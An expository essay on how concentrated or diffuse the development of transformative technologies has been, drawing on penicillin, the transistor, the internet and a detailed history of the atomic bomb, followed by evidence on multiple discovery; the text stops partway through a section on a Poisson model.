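# Concentrated and diffuse development of transformative technologies, and what the difference means for forecasting and governance

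## What makes the development of a technology concentrated or diffuse?

A transformative technology changes economies, societies or the balance of power on a large scale. Steam power, electricity, the computer and the atomic bomb all qualify, but their development differed greatly. A state programme with a known goal produced the bomb. Steam power, electricity and computing grew over decades from the work of scientists, engineers and firms in many places, most of whom had no common plan. Development is concentrated when a few ideas, organisations or inputs account for most of the result. It is diffuse when many contributors share in it, over many places and years, with no one in charge of the whole. Economists also use "diffusion" to mean the spread of a technology's use through an economy. "Adoption" is a less confusing word for that, since a technology developed in a single laboratory can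 still end up in every household.

Past technologies provide most of the evidence for anticipating and governing new ones. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) offers the bomb as a reference case for artificial intelligence (AI), synthetic biology and nanotechnology. All five major powers of the Second World War attempted a bomb, so historians can compare what delayed each one. Ord cautions that the newer technologies are not weapons, and that companies or open academic groups may now do work that governments did in the 1940s. How well such a case applies to newer technologies depends on which aspects of its development were concentrated.

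### From discovery to adoption

Discovery means finding out that something exists or happens in nature. Invention means devising a thing or process that uses that knowledge. Engineering means making the invention reliable, plentiful or cheap enough to matter, and adoption is the spread of its use.

Penicillin went through all four stages in under twenty years. The American Chemical Society, in *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, dates the discovery to 3 September 1928, when the London bacteriologist Alexander Fleming returned from holiday and saw that no bacteria were growing around the mould on one of his dishes. His paper of June 1929 mentioned medical use only in passing. Neither his assistants nor other chemists managed to purify the substance, and its most promising use seemed to be separating types of bacteria in the laboratory. Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and their colleagues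 at Oxford invented the drug. They began serious work on purification in 1939, protected mice from a deadly infection in 1940, and in February 1941 treated a policeman who was dying of an infected scratch. He improved within days but died after the supply ran out.

Supplying penicillin was an engineering problem, and it took far more people. A US Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found that corn-steep liquor, a by-product of milling, raised the yield tenfold. Its staff also searched for moulds that could grow throughout a deep tank instead of only on the surface of a dish. The most productive strain came from a mouldy cantaloupe in a Peoria fruit market, and researchers at two other institutions improved it with X-rays and ultraviolet light. The drug company Squibb worked out how to stop the tanks foaming, and Pfizer opened the first commercial deep-tank plant in March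 1944. American output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945. Adoption followed supply. Soldiers had priority, American pharmacies could sell the drug freely from March 1945, and British ones could sell it on prescription from June 1946. According to the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin*, a dose cost $20 in July 1943 and $0.55 three years later.

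Whether penicillin's development counts as concentrated therefore depends on the stage. In 1928 it consisted of one man's observation of a single dish, and by 1944 it involved a large part of an industry. Scientific understanding does not always come first, either. Engineers were building steam engines for about a century before physicists had a theory of heat that explained them. Nor is knowledge enough to ensure that the later work gets done. Ord treats political commitment as a separate requirement for the bomb, alongside the basic concepts and the engineering. Penicillin had no comparable backing for most of the 1930s, although the key observation had been published.

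### Five kinds of concentration

A writer who calls a technology's development concentrated may mean that a few ideas decided the outcome, that a few organisations did the work, that a state directed it, that some vital input had few sources, or that the developers kept it secret. These features do not always occur together, but it is easy to assume that they do because people commonly remember the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, as having all five.

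Penicillin's development depended on one decisive observation and many organisations. In 1943 the War Production Board, the agency that ran American war industry, looked into more than 175 companies and chose 21 to make the drug. The number of ideas, however, depends on how finely one divides the story. Corn-steep liquor and the cantaloupe strain were ideas or finds as well, and without something like them Fleming's mould would have stayed a curiosity. Ord met the same difficulty when he drew a diagram of everything the atomic bomb required. He could have kept splitting each item into smaller ones indefinitely, so he had to judge where to stop. Any count of the big ideas behind a technology involves a similar choice.

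Early development can be concentrated in one or a few organisations without being secret. The transistor, the electronic switch used in modern computing, came from Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. In April 1952, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*, Bell Labs gave a nine-day course on how to make transistors to more than 100 people from 40 companies, each of which had paid $25,000 for a patent licence. The companies included General Electric and RCA, as well as Texas Instruments and Sony, which were then small. Jack Morton, the engineer who led the programme, wanted to teach possible rivals because he expected AT&T to gain from their improvements. An analyst counting the organisations able to make a transistor would have found far more in 1953 than in 1948, largely because of one company's decision about licensing.

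The early internet developed with little secrecy or central control, even though the state funded and helped direct it. The US defence research agency DARPA paid for the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew, and awarded the contracts for its core software. But one of the ground rules that the DARPA engineer Robert Kahn set for joining networks was that nobody would control the operation of the whole. From 1969 the researchers shared their designs in the Requests for Comments, a series of memos that anyone could read and build on. *Brief History of the Internet* (Leiner, Cerf and colleagues, 1997), an account by people who helped build the network, credits much of its growth to that openness. It also reports that groups at MIT, the RAND Corporation and Britain's National Physical Laboratory all worked out packet switching, the method of sending data in small separate blocks, between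 1961 and 1967 without knowing of one another. The state also shaped the internet through the US National Science Foundation, which made the TCP/IP protocols compulsory on its own network in the 1980s and kept commercial traffic off that network's backbone so that private carriers would build their own.

An input can have thousands of users but only one supplier. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the circuits of the most advanced chips. The Decoder's *The company with a monopoly on AI's most critical machine is racing* reports that ASML plans for at least 60 standard machines in 2026, 36 percent more than in 2025. An input that has few suppliers and is hard to replace is a chokepoint, because whoever controls it has power over everything made with it. Whether that power lasts depends on substitutes. Ord notes that by the end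 of the Second World War, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore. But lower-grade ore was so abundant that they could not have kept uranium from other countries for long.

Secrecy can hide a technology's development from outsiders without preventing others from developing it too. In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Three researchers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had developed the method in secret by 1973, and the agency did not disclose this until 1997. Meanwhile, the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had arrived at the idea in the open, unaware of the British work, as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie* recounts. Similarly, eight countries developed pulse radar independently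 and in secret between 1934 and 1939. To people inside any one of those programmes, the work must have looked far more concentrated than it was.

### Weapons and general-purpose technologies

Another distinction cuts across these five, and it concerns what a technology is for. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a paper that appeared in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995, proposed that a few technologies drive growth across whole economies. Their general-purpose technologies meet three criteria. They are pervasive, they keep improving, and they prompt complementary inventions in the sectors that use them. (Economists shorten the term to GPT, which has nothing to do with the "GPT" in the names of OpenAI's models.)

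*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) shows why each criterion matters. Pervasiveness covers both the range of users and the variety of uses. Screws are used in almost every industry, but only to fasten things together, so they don't meet the variety requirement. The need for complementary inventions explains why the benefits come late. Factory owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The large gains came after they had rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor, which required better machine tools.

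The boundaries of the general-purpose category are unclear. Ding and Dafoe exclude aircraft because aircraft engines have few uses outside flight, though at least one earlier scholar included them. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet, but also the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering, which are technologies only in a broad sense. The criteria also don't specify who develops the technology. Semiconductors are on the Board's list, but the transistor came from one company's laboratory, with early help from the US Army Signal Corps, according to Ding and Dafoe. A general-purpose technology therefore need not have diffuse development, although the two often go together once a technology has found its many uses.

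A strategist can ask who will get a weapon first, how many they will have and what it will do, but electricity's military effect had no single start date and could not be counted in units. Ding and Dafoe trace that effect from the dynamo of 1871 and the steam turbine generator of 1884, through wireless telegraphy, searchlights, submarine motors and electric fire control, to an influence on nearly every branch of the armed forces decades later. Part of the effect was indirect, because electrified factories could produce more arms. They argue that the advantage went to armed forces with a strong civilian electrical industry behind them. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in battle in 1904, but it could not exploit electrification as Britain did, and its electricity output per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Other scholars had instead expected technologies developed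 by private firms at fairly low fixed cost to spread quickly and narrow the gap between leaders and laggards. One historical case cannot settle that dispute, but this one does show that questions about skills, industry and change over decades are more useful for understanding a general-purpose technology than the date of a first test.

Dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military applications, can also be hard to regulate. Every general-purpose technology is dual-use, but many dual-use technologies are not general-purpose. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that the prospects for arms control depend on how easily an inspector can tell military from civilian uses, and on how deeply the technology is embedded in military organisations and the civilian economy, rather than on dual use as such. A commentary in War on the Rocks applies this to biotechnology.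 A fermenter may hold beer, a vaccine or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons, so inspectors need to look closely at what the owner least wants to show. The commentary adds that ordinary politics also helped to defeat inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. *AI and Arms Control* argues that AI has so many civilian uses that a ban on all military applications is probably infeasible, though limits on particular uses remain possible.

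The difference between a weapon and a general-purpose technology is also the most common objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that make the comparison and concluded that it can be useful even where the two differ, because it is worth knowing that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That seems right, as long as the writer says which feature of the nuclear case is supposed to apply to AI.

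### Four terms from AI

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A frontier developer is an organisation that builds AI models at or near the highest current capability. An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are publicly available. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary.

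Some of these terms correspond to the kinds of concentration. Several proposals in Hatz's review treat advanced chips, the source of compute, much as nuclear treaties treat uranium and plutonium. Counting frontier developers shows how few organisations do the leading work, and a developer that releases an open-weight model gives up a large part of its secrecy.

### Two practical questions

How well people can foresee a technology depends on the stage the work has reached and on whether the people doing it publish. A reader of Fleming's 1929 paper on penicillin had almost no chance of foreseeing mass-produced antibiotics. Someone at the meeting American officials held with drug companies in Washington in October 1941 had a fair chance, because by then the drug had worked in patients and the list of obstacles to making more of it was short.

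A government that wants to act on a technology needs something it can control or inspect, such as a short list of firms, a scarce material or a use that inspectors can recognise. In 1943 the War Production Board could steer the supply of penicillin through 21 companies, by giving them priority for building materials and deciding where all of their output went. The internet's designers left no office from which anyone could have controlled their network in this way.

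## How concentrated was the making of the atomic bomb?

The atomic bomb is the standard example of concentrated development, and the last three years of the work fit that description well. In those years, one government paid for the work, one general ran it, and about four-fifths of the money went to two sites. But the science behind the bomb came from laboratories in several countries, which published most of their results until 1940. By the end of 1941, all five major powers had started atomic programmes.

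### Fission and the chain reaction

Scientists had talked about atomic energy for decades before anyone knew how to release it. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, trace the discussion to the discovery of radioactivity in 1896. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as a storehouse of explosives that might need only a suitable detonator, and by 1914 H. G. Wells had published a novel about atomic bombs. But in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, called it "moonshine" to think that anyone could use atomic energy with the means then available.

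Fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus by a neutron, was the missing process. Enrico Fermi's team in Italy caused it in 1934 without recognising it, believing they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested the same year that the nucleus might be breaking apart, but she offered no proof and few took notice. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence in Berlin in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks. Hahn published almost immediately, despite his worries about the Nazi government.

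The discovery of fission does not seem to have depended on one laboratory. Physicists had missed it for four years, but when the Germans found it, other laboratories were close behind. The historian of nuclear weapons Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, quotes a letter in which the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence claimed that his colleague Philip Abelson had been about to find fission. If the Germans had kept quiet, Lawrence wrote, Americans would have found it within a few weeks. Lawrence was arguing against scientific secrecy, so he had a reason to make the discovery sound inevitable. But Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie were also doing similar experiments in Paris, so a long German lead seems unlikely.

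A bomb also needed a chain reaction, in which the neutrons from each split nucleus split more than one other. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of this in London in 1933, and Lev Landau thought of it in the Soviet Union in 1934. Ord knows of nobody else who did so before 1939. Once the news of fission spread that January, any good nuclear physicist could have the idea, and Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each had it independently within about a week.

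The ideas that followed also occurred to physicists in several countries. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, lists the discoveries that led to the bomb and concludes that none of them alone showed how to build it. By early 1940, groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had all worked out that a nuclear reactor could keep itself running. In May 1940 the Princeton physicist Louis Turner saw that a reactor could make plutonium, a new element that might serve in a bomb. German physicists had the same idea in July, and British physicists in early 1941.

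According to Badash and colleagues, it was widely known in 1939 that fission had brought an atomic bomb closer, but nuclear physicists assumed that the next generation would build it if anyone did. Governments were interested but spent little. The German war office started a secret project in April 1939, and the British government followed in 1940. Japan had about 100 researchers at work soon after its programme began in 1941. The Soviet Union had an official programme from 1939, cut it back when Germany invaded in 1941, and resumed it in 1943 with about 20 scientists.

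### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Szilard had been trying to restrict this knowledge since before fission was discovered. He applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and gave it to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. Weart reports that leading British physicists suspected he wanted the patent for the money and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which it was with the materials he then had in mind.

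In January 1939 Szilard was in New York, where he argued for secrecy to Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being conservative, but to Fermi that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while to Szilard it meant assuming the chain reaction would work and taking precautions. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie about the danger and promised to cable if physicists in America agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris. His letter didn't mention secrecy, but it did say he was working on fission, so the French learned they had a competitor. When no cable came, they assumed Szilard had given up.

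By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found that fission releases neutrons, and they sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Szilard and his fellow refugee Edward Teller then argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disagreed, but he accepted the majority's decision and asked the journal to wait. On 18 March the French published the same finding in *Nature*. They had not yet published the crucial number of neutrons released per fission, so Szilard's friends kept seeking support for withholding results. Two prominent British physicists promised support, Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts, and the editor of the *Physical Review* also joined. The French were asked by telegram to delay further papers.

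The French refused, and on 22 April they published a figure high enough for a chain reaction. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle, but Weart also found practical motives. The French team wanted money to develop nuclear power and might not get it if somebody else published first. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to such a pact, especially as the request came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. Weart suggests that the French might have taken a letter from Fermi or Bohr more seriously. Smyth (1945), in the official American account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, adds that the French refused partly because an American letter on the subject had gone to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

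Katja Grace studied Szilard's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. MIRI's summary of her findings, *New report* (2015), says Joliot-Curie's publication caused several powers to start weapons programmes. The timing supports this, since German officials held their secret meeting on fission a week after the April paper. But three physicists had thought of the chain reaction within days of hearing about fission, so other governments would probably have learned of it before long.

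Secrecy later worked better, though according to Smyth publication continued freely for about another year, apart from a few papers that their authors held back. During 1940 Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite, a material for reactors, and persuaded Turner to withhold his letter on plutonium. American physicists then began to censor themselves systematically. As late as 1946, three of them were discussing by mail whether it was time to publish the withheld papers, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024).

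It is uncertain how much Szilard's secrecy campaign delayed Germany. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and rejected it, so they had to rely on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Fermi's withheld paper might have shown them their mistake, but Soviet physicists published a correct measurement in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans appear not to have noticed. MIRI concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project, though perhaps without much effect, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. His campaign also alerted Soviet physicists, who saw that well-known American names had vanished from the journals and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb.

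### Required steps and alternative routes

Since the basic ideas were so widely available, something else has to explain why only one country had a bomb by 1945. Ord's diagram of what the bomb required helps to answer this. It is a tree in which each part divides into smaller parts, joined in one of two ways. With "and", a programme has to complete every part. With "or", any one of them is enough. The top of the tree amounts to this:

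*atomic bomb = basic concepts AND major political commitment AND (uranium bomb OR plutonium bomb)*

The two basic concepts, fission and the chain reaction, are both necessary. The uranium route requires enough uranium-235, a rare form of the metal that several methods could separate from the rest. The plutonium route requires a reactor, and more than one kind would work. A programme succeeds when it has completed every necessary step and, wherever there are alternatives, at least one of them.

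Ord also grades the steps by difficulty. An easy step is one almost every major power could manage in under a year. An extreme step took many years of scientific work around the world, or the largest industrial project yet attempted. He bases the grades on how long each step took and how many programmes failed at it, but they are partly a matter of judgement. The tree leaves out the order of the steps and the looser connections between them. For example, what physicists learned about uranium from reactors helped with the uranium bomb, even though that bomb did not strictly require a reactor.

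The "or" branches protect a programme from failure only if its scientists know that the alternatives exist. The Germans ruled out one route because of their graphite error and never rechecked it. British physicists made the same mistake, but the Americans corrected them. Soviet physicists did not know about the plutonium route until spies reported it in 1943. The American programme knew all the routes and followed them in parallel, but it gave up on separating uranium with centrifuges, a method that small American and Soviet teams got to work after the war.

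Ord also distinguishes between two kinds of effort that a step may need. "Insight" is sudden progress by very talented people, such as a theoretical breakthrough. "Grind" is steady progress that a government can buy with large amounts of money or less skilled labour. Most tasks need some of each. Discovering fission needed insight and cost little, while separating uranium-235 needed so much grind that many early scientists doubted any country could do it.

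The American project spent most of its money on industrial work rather than science. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took 60 percent of the budget, and the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, took 20 percent. Scientific work, both theoretical and practical, took about 8 percent, half of it at the Los Alamos laboratory. About two-thirds of the budget paid for construction rather than operations.

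Spending understates the role of insight, however, because scientists were cheap to employ but very hard to find. The Atomic Heritage Foundation, which documents the project's history, estimates that between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists were involved. Ord doubts that any country could have gained many more elite scientists during the war, whatever it paid. Soon after Hitler came to power, Germany lost ten physicists and four chemists who had won or would later win Nobel prizes, along with half of its nuclear physicists whose work had been cited before 1933. Some of them became central to the British and American programmes, so persecution in Germany helped to concentrate talent among its enemies.

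### From a slow committee to a vast project

The United States took 6.5 years to get from the discovery of fission to a working bomb, and for more than half of that time its government made little effort. The government was not seriously involved for the first half-year or so. In August 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein sent President Franklin Roosevelt a letter about the possibility of a bomb, and Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, a government scientist. The programme spent $15 million over roughly the next three years and $1.8 billion, about 120 times as much, in the three years after that.

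The Einstein letter contributed little to that increase. By early 1941, according to Wellerstein, the committee had concluded that bombs were possible in theory but that nobody was likely to build one soon. A British committee known as MAUD came to the opposite view in July 1941, although it greatly underestimated the cost. Briggs filed its report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and told Lawrence about the results. Lawrence and others won over Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research and had resisted a larger effort. Bush's group took over the work from the committee. In September 1942 the project received top priority for supplies, and General Leslie Groves took charge. Ord dates the start of the Manhattan Project proper to that month.

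At its peak in June 1944, the Manhattan Project employed a little over 125,000 people, or almost one in every thousand Americans. Many workers left because of bad conditions, so about 500,000 people worked on it at some point. Spending peaked at about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) in 1944. The total came to about $30 billion in 2016 prices, as much as the United States spent on the rest of the war every nine days.

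Much of the project's money went toward speed. In *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, his notes on Richard Rhodes's history, the computer scientist Barak (2023) observes that the project's managers repeatedly paid for several methods at once so that the failure of one would not delay them. When copper ran short, the US Treasury lent them 15,000 tons of silver for one of the uranium plants. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and yielded fewer bombs. A government with more time could have chosen the cheaper route, but Groves's managers completed both, and the United States dropped the two kinds of bomb three days apart in August 1945.

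Britain also contributed to the American bomb. In 1943 it effectively merged its programme with the American one and sent scientists to Los Alamos. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb during the war without British help. Groves contradicted himself, describing the help as useful but not vital, but also saying that without British interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima. Wellerstein agrees with the second remark, at least about Britain's push in 1941, without which he thinks an American bomb by the summer of 1945 was unlikely.

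Because so much depended on one government's decision, a few people could make a large difference. Briggs kept the MAUD report from American scientists for five months, and Oliphant's journey ended the delay. Ord estimates that some individuals may have moved the date of the first bomb by a year or more, though he admits that his list of them favours people whose actions left good records. Even so, it is hard to find an official who could have delayed the worldwide study of fission by five months in 1939.

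### The race with Germany

Fear of a German bomb led many scientists to join the British and American programmes. Frisch and his colleague Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Britain, wrote in 1940 that no shelter would protect people from such a weapon and that the best defence was to be able to threaten retaliation with a similar one. The fear was reasonable. German scientists had discovered fission, and their government had acted early. In April 1942, German scientists showed that an experimental reactor could produce more neutrons than it absorbed, three months before the Americans did. Germany also had the industrial capacity, since it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project.

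In June 1942, the German leadership decided against a full bomb programme. Its advisers expected the work to take three or four years, which was too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the workers and materials for other things. German physicists continued with reactor research on a small scale. Groves took over the American project three months after that decision, so the United States spent almost all of the money after Germany, its supposed rival, had dropped out.

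Better intelligence might have revealed that the German bomb programme was failing. Ord finds it surprising that Britain and the United States spied so little on the programme when they went to such trouble to sabotage its heavy water supply. American agents began a serious search for it in Germany only after the Normandy landings of June 1944. Late that year the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that there was no German bomb to deter and resigned from the Manhattan Project, the only scientist to leave for that reason. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail.

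Ord considers the scientists' decision to start reasonable given what they knew. Accurate reports before 1942 would have made them hurry, because Germany did have an active programme then. News of the American effort would also very likely have led Germany to expand its own. But ignorance was dangerous too. In 1943 some of the leading American scientists began theoretical work on radioactive poisons because they feared that Germany might use them first, and they stopped once they judged such an attack unlikely. Accurate information about the German programme would have been most useful between mid-1942 and the end of 1944. Even then it might not have stopped the project, since nearly all of Rotblat's colleagues stayed on after Germany had surrendered.

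### Spies and imitators

While the Americans worried about Germany, the Soviet Union was collecting their secrets. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official with access to secret war files, passed on a summary of the MAUD report. Soviet physicists may have seen it slightly before American ones did. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, later supplied detailed documents from inside the laboratory. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, noted in 1944 that the latest batch of papers he had received ran to about 3,000 pages. Most of the agents were communists or sympathisers, and Soviet recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better than money. The Soviet Union was also an ally at the time, which made spying for it feel less like treason.

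Estimates of the time that Soviet spying saved range from one to two years. Rhodes gives two, mainly because Soviet physicists learned about the plutonium route in March 1943 instead of in August 1945, when the US government published Smyth's report. But until Hiroshima their programme was too small to make full use of a head start, so one year seems just as plausible. According to Kurchatov, uranium that Soviet forces captured in Germany also brought forward the country's first plutonium reactor by about a year.

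The bombing of Hiroshima revealed what may have been the most valuable secret, that a bomb was possible at all. Before 1945, a government might spend a fortune on a bomb and get nothing. Ord compares this to an auction in which every bidder pays but only bids above some unknown level win anything. After August 1945 everyone knew that a large enough programme would succeed, and Stalin greatly expanded his.

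Many scientists had expected secrecy to fail. According to CERN Courier, members of the project's Chicago laboratory tried during the war to warn policymakers that the underlying ideas would get out and that many nations could make bombs if they had the material. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* quotes the founders of what became the Federation of American Scientists, who argued after the war that there was "no secret to be kept". Bohr had wanted to go further, and in 1944 he proposed telling the Soviet government about the bomb before anyone used it, hoping to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt was receptive, but Winston Churchill rejected the idea, and neither knew how much Soviet agents had already sent to Moscow.

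The imitation lag is the time between the first developer's success and a rival's equivalent. The dates in Ord's account give the following lags for nuclear weapons, including fusion (or hydrogen) bombs, a later and more powerful type.

| State | First fission bomb | Years after the US | First fusion bomb | Years after the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 1 |
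| United Kingdom | 1952 | 7 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 1968 | 16 |
| China | 1964 | 19 | 1967 | 15 |

The Soviet date for fusion is disputable, because the 1953 device got most of its power from fission. The Soviet Union first tested a true fusion bomb in 1955, which would make its lag behind the United States three years. China took 19 years to match the American fission bomb but only three more to build a fusion bomb, overtaking France.

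These lags depended on more than how long knowledge took to spread. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and knew the American project from the inside, yet Britain tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union did. In Ord's terms, Britain had the insight by 1945 but still had to supply the commitment and the grind. Soviet espionage cannot explain why Britain took longer, because the British had little need to spy.

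### Without the American programme

Barak thinks that if the US government had left the matter with Briggs's committee, the bomb would have arrived several years later, and several countries would then have built one at about the same time. He argues that physicists in six countries had seen the possibility independently, and that the cost of a technical advance falls steeply over time. He points to the many countries that later built a bomb, or came close to being able to, for far less than the United States spent.

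The low cost of the later programmes is weaker evidence than it seems. Those countries knew that a bomb would work, and they could read the Smyth Report, the official American account of how the project built one, although it left out key technical details. Without the Manhattan Project, they would have had neither advantage.

No other wartime programme was close to building a bomb. Britain had excellent physicists but could not spare the industrial capacity, Germany had given up on a full programme, and Japan was short of uranium. The Soviet effort was tiny in 1943 and owed much of its direction to reports from the American and British projects. If no one had built the bomb during the war, a government would have had to spend a noticeable share of its national income in peacetime on a weapon that might never work. The rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union might have persuaded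 one of them to do so, but without the fear of Hitler, it would have had less reason to hurry.

Without the Manhattan Project, the first atomic bomb would therefore probably have come several years later, possibly a decade. The physics would have been available to everyone throughout. The project determined when the first bomb was built and who owned it, and the United States might not otherwise have had four years as the only nuclear power.

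## Can a transformative technology be traced to a single discovery or inventor?

Multiple discovery means that two or more people or teams independently make the same discovery or invention. The more common it is, the less a technology depends on any one person. Elisha Gray and Alexander Graham Bell filed papers for a telephone on the same day in February 1876, Joseph Swan and Thomas Edison patented light bulbs in the same year, and several physicists independently discovered the nuclear chain reaction. Popular histories credit Bell with the telephone and Edison with the light bulb, just as they credit James Watt with the steam engine.

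### Lists of multiple discoveries

*Are Inventions Inevitable?*, by the Columbia University sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), contains the best-known list of parallel discoveries, with 148 cases. According to the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. At least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist, regardless of who makes it.

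They looked only for multiple discoveries, so their list cannot show how common such discoveries are. It is also biased towards famous inventions, whose rival claimants left the most letters and lawsuits.

By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had gathered about 260 cases of "multiples", discoveries made independently by more than one scientist. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he held that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so the ones made only once need a special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many of his findings unpublished. Other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing of his work. But Merton's claim is hard to test, because whenever nobody repeats a discovery, he could answer that news of it stopped other people from looking.

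Merton was more cautious about calling discoveries "inevitable". Historians know who made a discovery, but they rarely know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, warned that if funders paid only one team per problem to avoid duplication, they might get no solution at all. He also thought genius mattered, because although other people would eventually have made each of a great scientist's discoveries, it would have taken a considerable number of them to make them all.

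For a more recent survey of inventions, *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley (2011; published in the *Michigan Law Review* in 2012) went through published histories of famous inventions such as the steamboat, the aeroplane, radio and television. He concluded that almost all of them either came from two or more teams at about the same time or grew in small steps from many people's work. He also cites evidence that 90 to 98 percent of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. That figure covers only inventions that ended up in court, where there is always a second party, and most inventions are never litigated.

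### Measured rates

Researchers need a whole population of discoveries, including obscure ones, to measure how common multiple discovery is. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews several attempts. In one, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic scientists and mathematicians in 1966. Sixty-three percent said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, and 1.2 percent said it had already happened with their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 percent.

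Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein had better data, from structural biology. Researchers in that field work out the shapes of proteins and deposit their results in a shared data bank before publication, usually in confidence. Hill and Stein could therefore use the deposits, rather than anyone's memory, to see when two teams had been working on the same protein. They found that this happened with 2.9 percent of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

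The management scholar Michaël Bikard took a different approach in 2020. He wrote an algorithm to find pairs of papers that other scientists repeatedly cite together inside the same brackets, assuming that such papers report the same idea. It found 10,927 pairs. Many had similar wording and appeared back to back in the same journal issue, which is one way editors share credit. But Clancy points out that a pair qualified only if each paper had at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both was available. The method therefore misses neglected work, and dividing the number of pairs by the total number of papers would not give a meaningful rate. The method would also be hard to apply to inventions. Bikard notes in INSEAD Knowledge that scientific institutions can share credit among several teams, while the institutions around technological invention do not.

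Patent records give much lower figures. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first person to invent something rather than the first to apply, so the patent office had to settle disputes between rival applicants. Clancy compared 1,329 such decisions from 1998 to 2014 with the 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period, a rate of about 0.02 percent. He also used patents that later led the office to reject someone else's application to estimate that inventors might reinvent up to 8 percent of patented inventions over a decade. But some of those later applicants may have been copying, and others may have dropped their work when they found the earlier patent.

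The rate is far higher for historically important inventions. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter looked for parallel efforts on about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from a Wikipedia timeline. He found some kind of parallel effort for 105 (55 percent). For 72 (38 percent), more than one inventor succeeded or came close. The rates varied little between types of invention, such as chemical, mechanical and electrical.

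Potter's figures probably differ from the others mostly because the inventions were important, and problems that look important attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Proteins solved by more than one team also led to papers with more citations over the next five years, an average of 26 compared with 17. A high rate for famous inventions can therefore coexist with a low rate for research as a whole.

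### The Poisson model

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton used a simple model of chance to interpret the lists. Suppose that many people each have a small chance of making a certain discovery within some period, and that one person's success does not affect anyone else's. If people make the discovery *m* times on average, the Poisson distribution gives the probability that they make it exactly *k* times:

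*P(k) = e^−m · m^k / k!*

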